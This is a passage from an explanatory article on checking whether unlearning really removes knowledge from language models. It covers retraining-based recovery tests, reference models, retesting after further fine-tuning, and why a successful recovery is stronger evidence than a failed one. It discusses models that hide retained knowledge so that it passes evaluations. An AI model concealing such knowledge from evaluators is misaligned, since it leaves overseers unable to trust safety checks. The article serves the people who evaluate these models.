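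Some models fail to recover forgotten material because they have become bad at learning anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) trained three unlearned versions of a small Llama model on news articles and measured how well they learned the new task and how much forgotten material returned. The version that recovered the least would have looked the most secure from its final scores alone, but it also learned the least. A version trained with the paper's full method learned the new task best, scoring 85.2, while its score on the forgotten material rose by only 0.9 points. With ordinary unlearning, the model scored 82.0 on the new task and its score on the forgotten material rose by 2.9 points.

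The invented middle case needs the same check. The tester can teach all three models new facts in the same format. If the altered model learns them as quickly as the others, a general learning problem probably doesn't explain its R of 0.50.

### Testing again after further training

A model that has passed every test so far may fail after its next update. *DurableUn* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models for 50 steps on 200 general examples of instructions and answers, unrelated to the removed material. This fine-tuning raised accuracy on the forget set from 2.8% to 43.6% when the material had been removed by gradient ascent, and from 3.7% to 11.3% and from 1.1% to 22.2% for two other removal methods.

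With the method that *DurableUn* proposes, accuracy fell from 4.0% to zero. But with the same settings, accuracy on retained material was only 4.5% before the extra training, so the model may have resisted recovery because it had lost knowledge in general.

Unrelated training can restore knowledge because a network uses the same features for many purposes. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied this in networks small enough for researchers to see how each feature works. They erased one logical condition that a network had learned, then trained the network on others. Nearly all of the resulting change in the weights moved them back toward their values before the erasure. The networks had encoded the erased condition partly with features that other conditions also needed, so training on those conditions repaired the shared features.

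The reference model has to go through the same update, for two reasons. First, as Yoon and colleagues point out, harmless training should ideally not bring out the forgotten material in a model that never learned it, and the tester can confirm this only by trying. Second, the update may change the reference model too. In Gulati and Wunder's study, a routine update moved a model trained without the forgotten records 5% to 9% of the way towards the model trained on them, although it had still never seen those records in fine-tuning.

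The follow-up needs several measurements, not just one at the end. Recall of old facts can collapse, recover and then erode during a single course of fine-tuning, so a single test could fall in any of these three phases. Xu, Du and colleagues likewise note that passing a series of checks guarantees nothing about the times between them. For a model in use, it makes sense to test whenever the developer trains it further or rounds its weights.

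### Why success proves more than failure

Recovery beyond the never-trained model shows that something survived. No amount of processing can produce information about an answer if neither the weights nor the retraining data contain any. In the notation of the information definition, let Y be the answer, U(θ) the altered model's weights and θ′ the weights after retraining. If the retraining data are independent of both the answer and the altered weights, then

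I(θ′; Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y).

If the retrained model answers correctly more often than chance would predict, the altered model must already have held information about the answer. One successful attempt at retraining is enough to show this, even if a hundred others failed.

The conclusion still depends on the controls. If the retraining facts give clues to the held-out ones, or if the reference model is weaker in general, the altered model can do better than the reference model without having kept the facts. The altered model may also have kept only part of a fact, such as familiarity with a name, which is why Zhou compared models with matched histories.

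If a capability does not recover, that shows only that the methods tried did not restore it. To show by testing that it was erased, one would have to rule out every method of recovery, including those nobody has invented. Zhou is equally cautious about the models that had learned a wrong answer. They showed no advantage over the exposed models, but the uncertainty was large enough to allow a difference in either direction.

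A positive result from retraining is stronger evidence than a negative one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of all altered models still hold the knowledge, and that retraining reveals it in 70% of those and gives a false alarm in 5% of the rest. A positive result would then raise the probability that a model holds the knowledge from 50% to 93%, while a negative result would lower it only to 24%.

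A second failure would lower it to about 9% if the two attempts were independent, but they seldom are. If the model's facts are hidden in a way that ordinary fine-tuning cannot reverse, repeating the same fine-tuning will fail for the same reason and provide almost no new evidence, so trying a different method is more informative.

Testers can estimate a figure like the 70% by building models that they know contain hidden knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with the concealed birthdays. But a method that finds the knowledge in those models may miss knowledge that was hidden in a different way.

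A report of a negative result should therefore describe the recovery attempts, as in "No recovery beyond the reference after six learning rates, two question formats and 5,000 training facts." Others can check that claim and try to overturn it. No such test can show that the knowledge has been erased. Xu, Du and colleagues use "certificate" only for cases with a mathematical proof whose assumptions fit the model and data.
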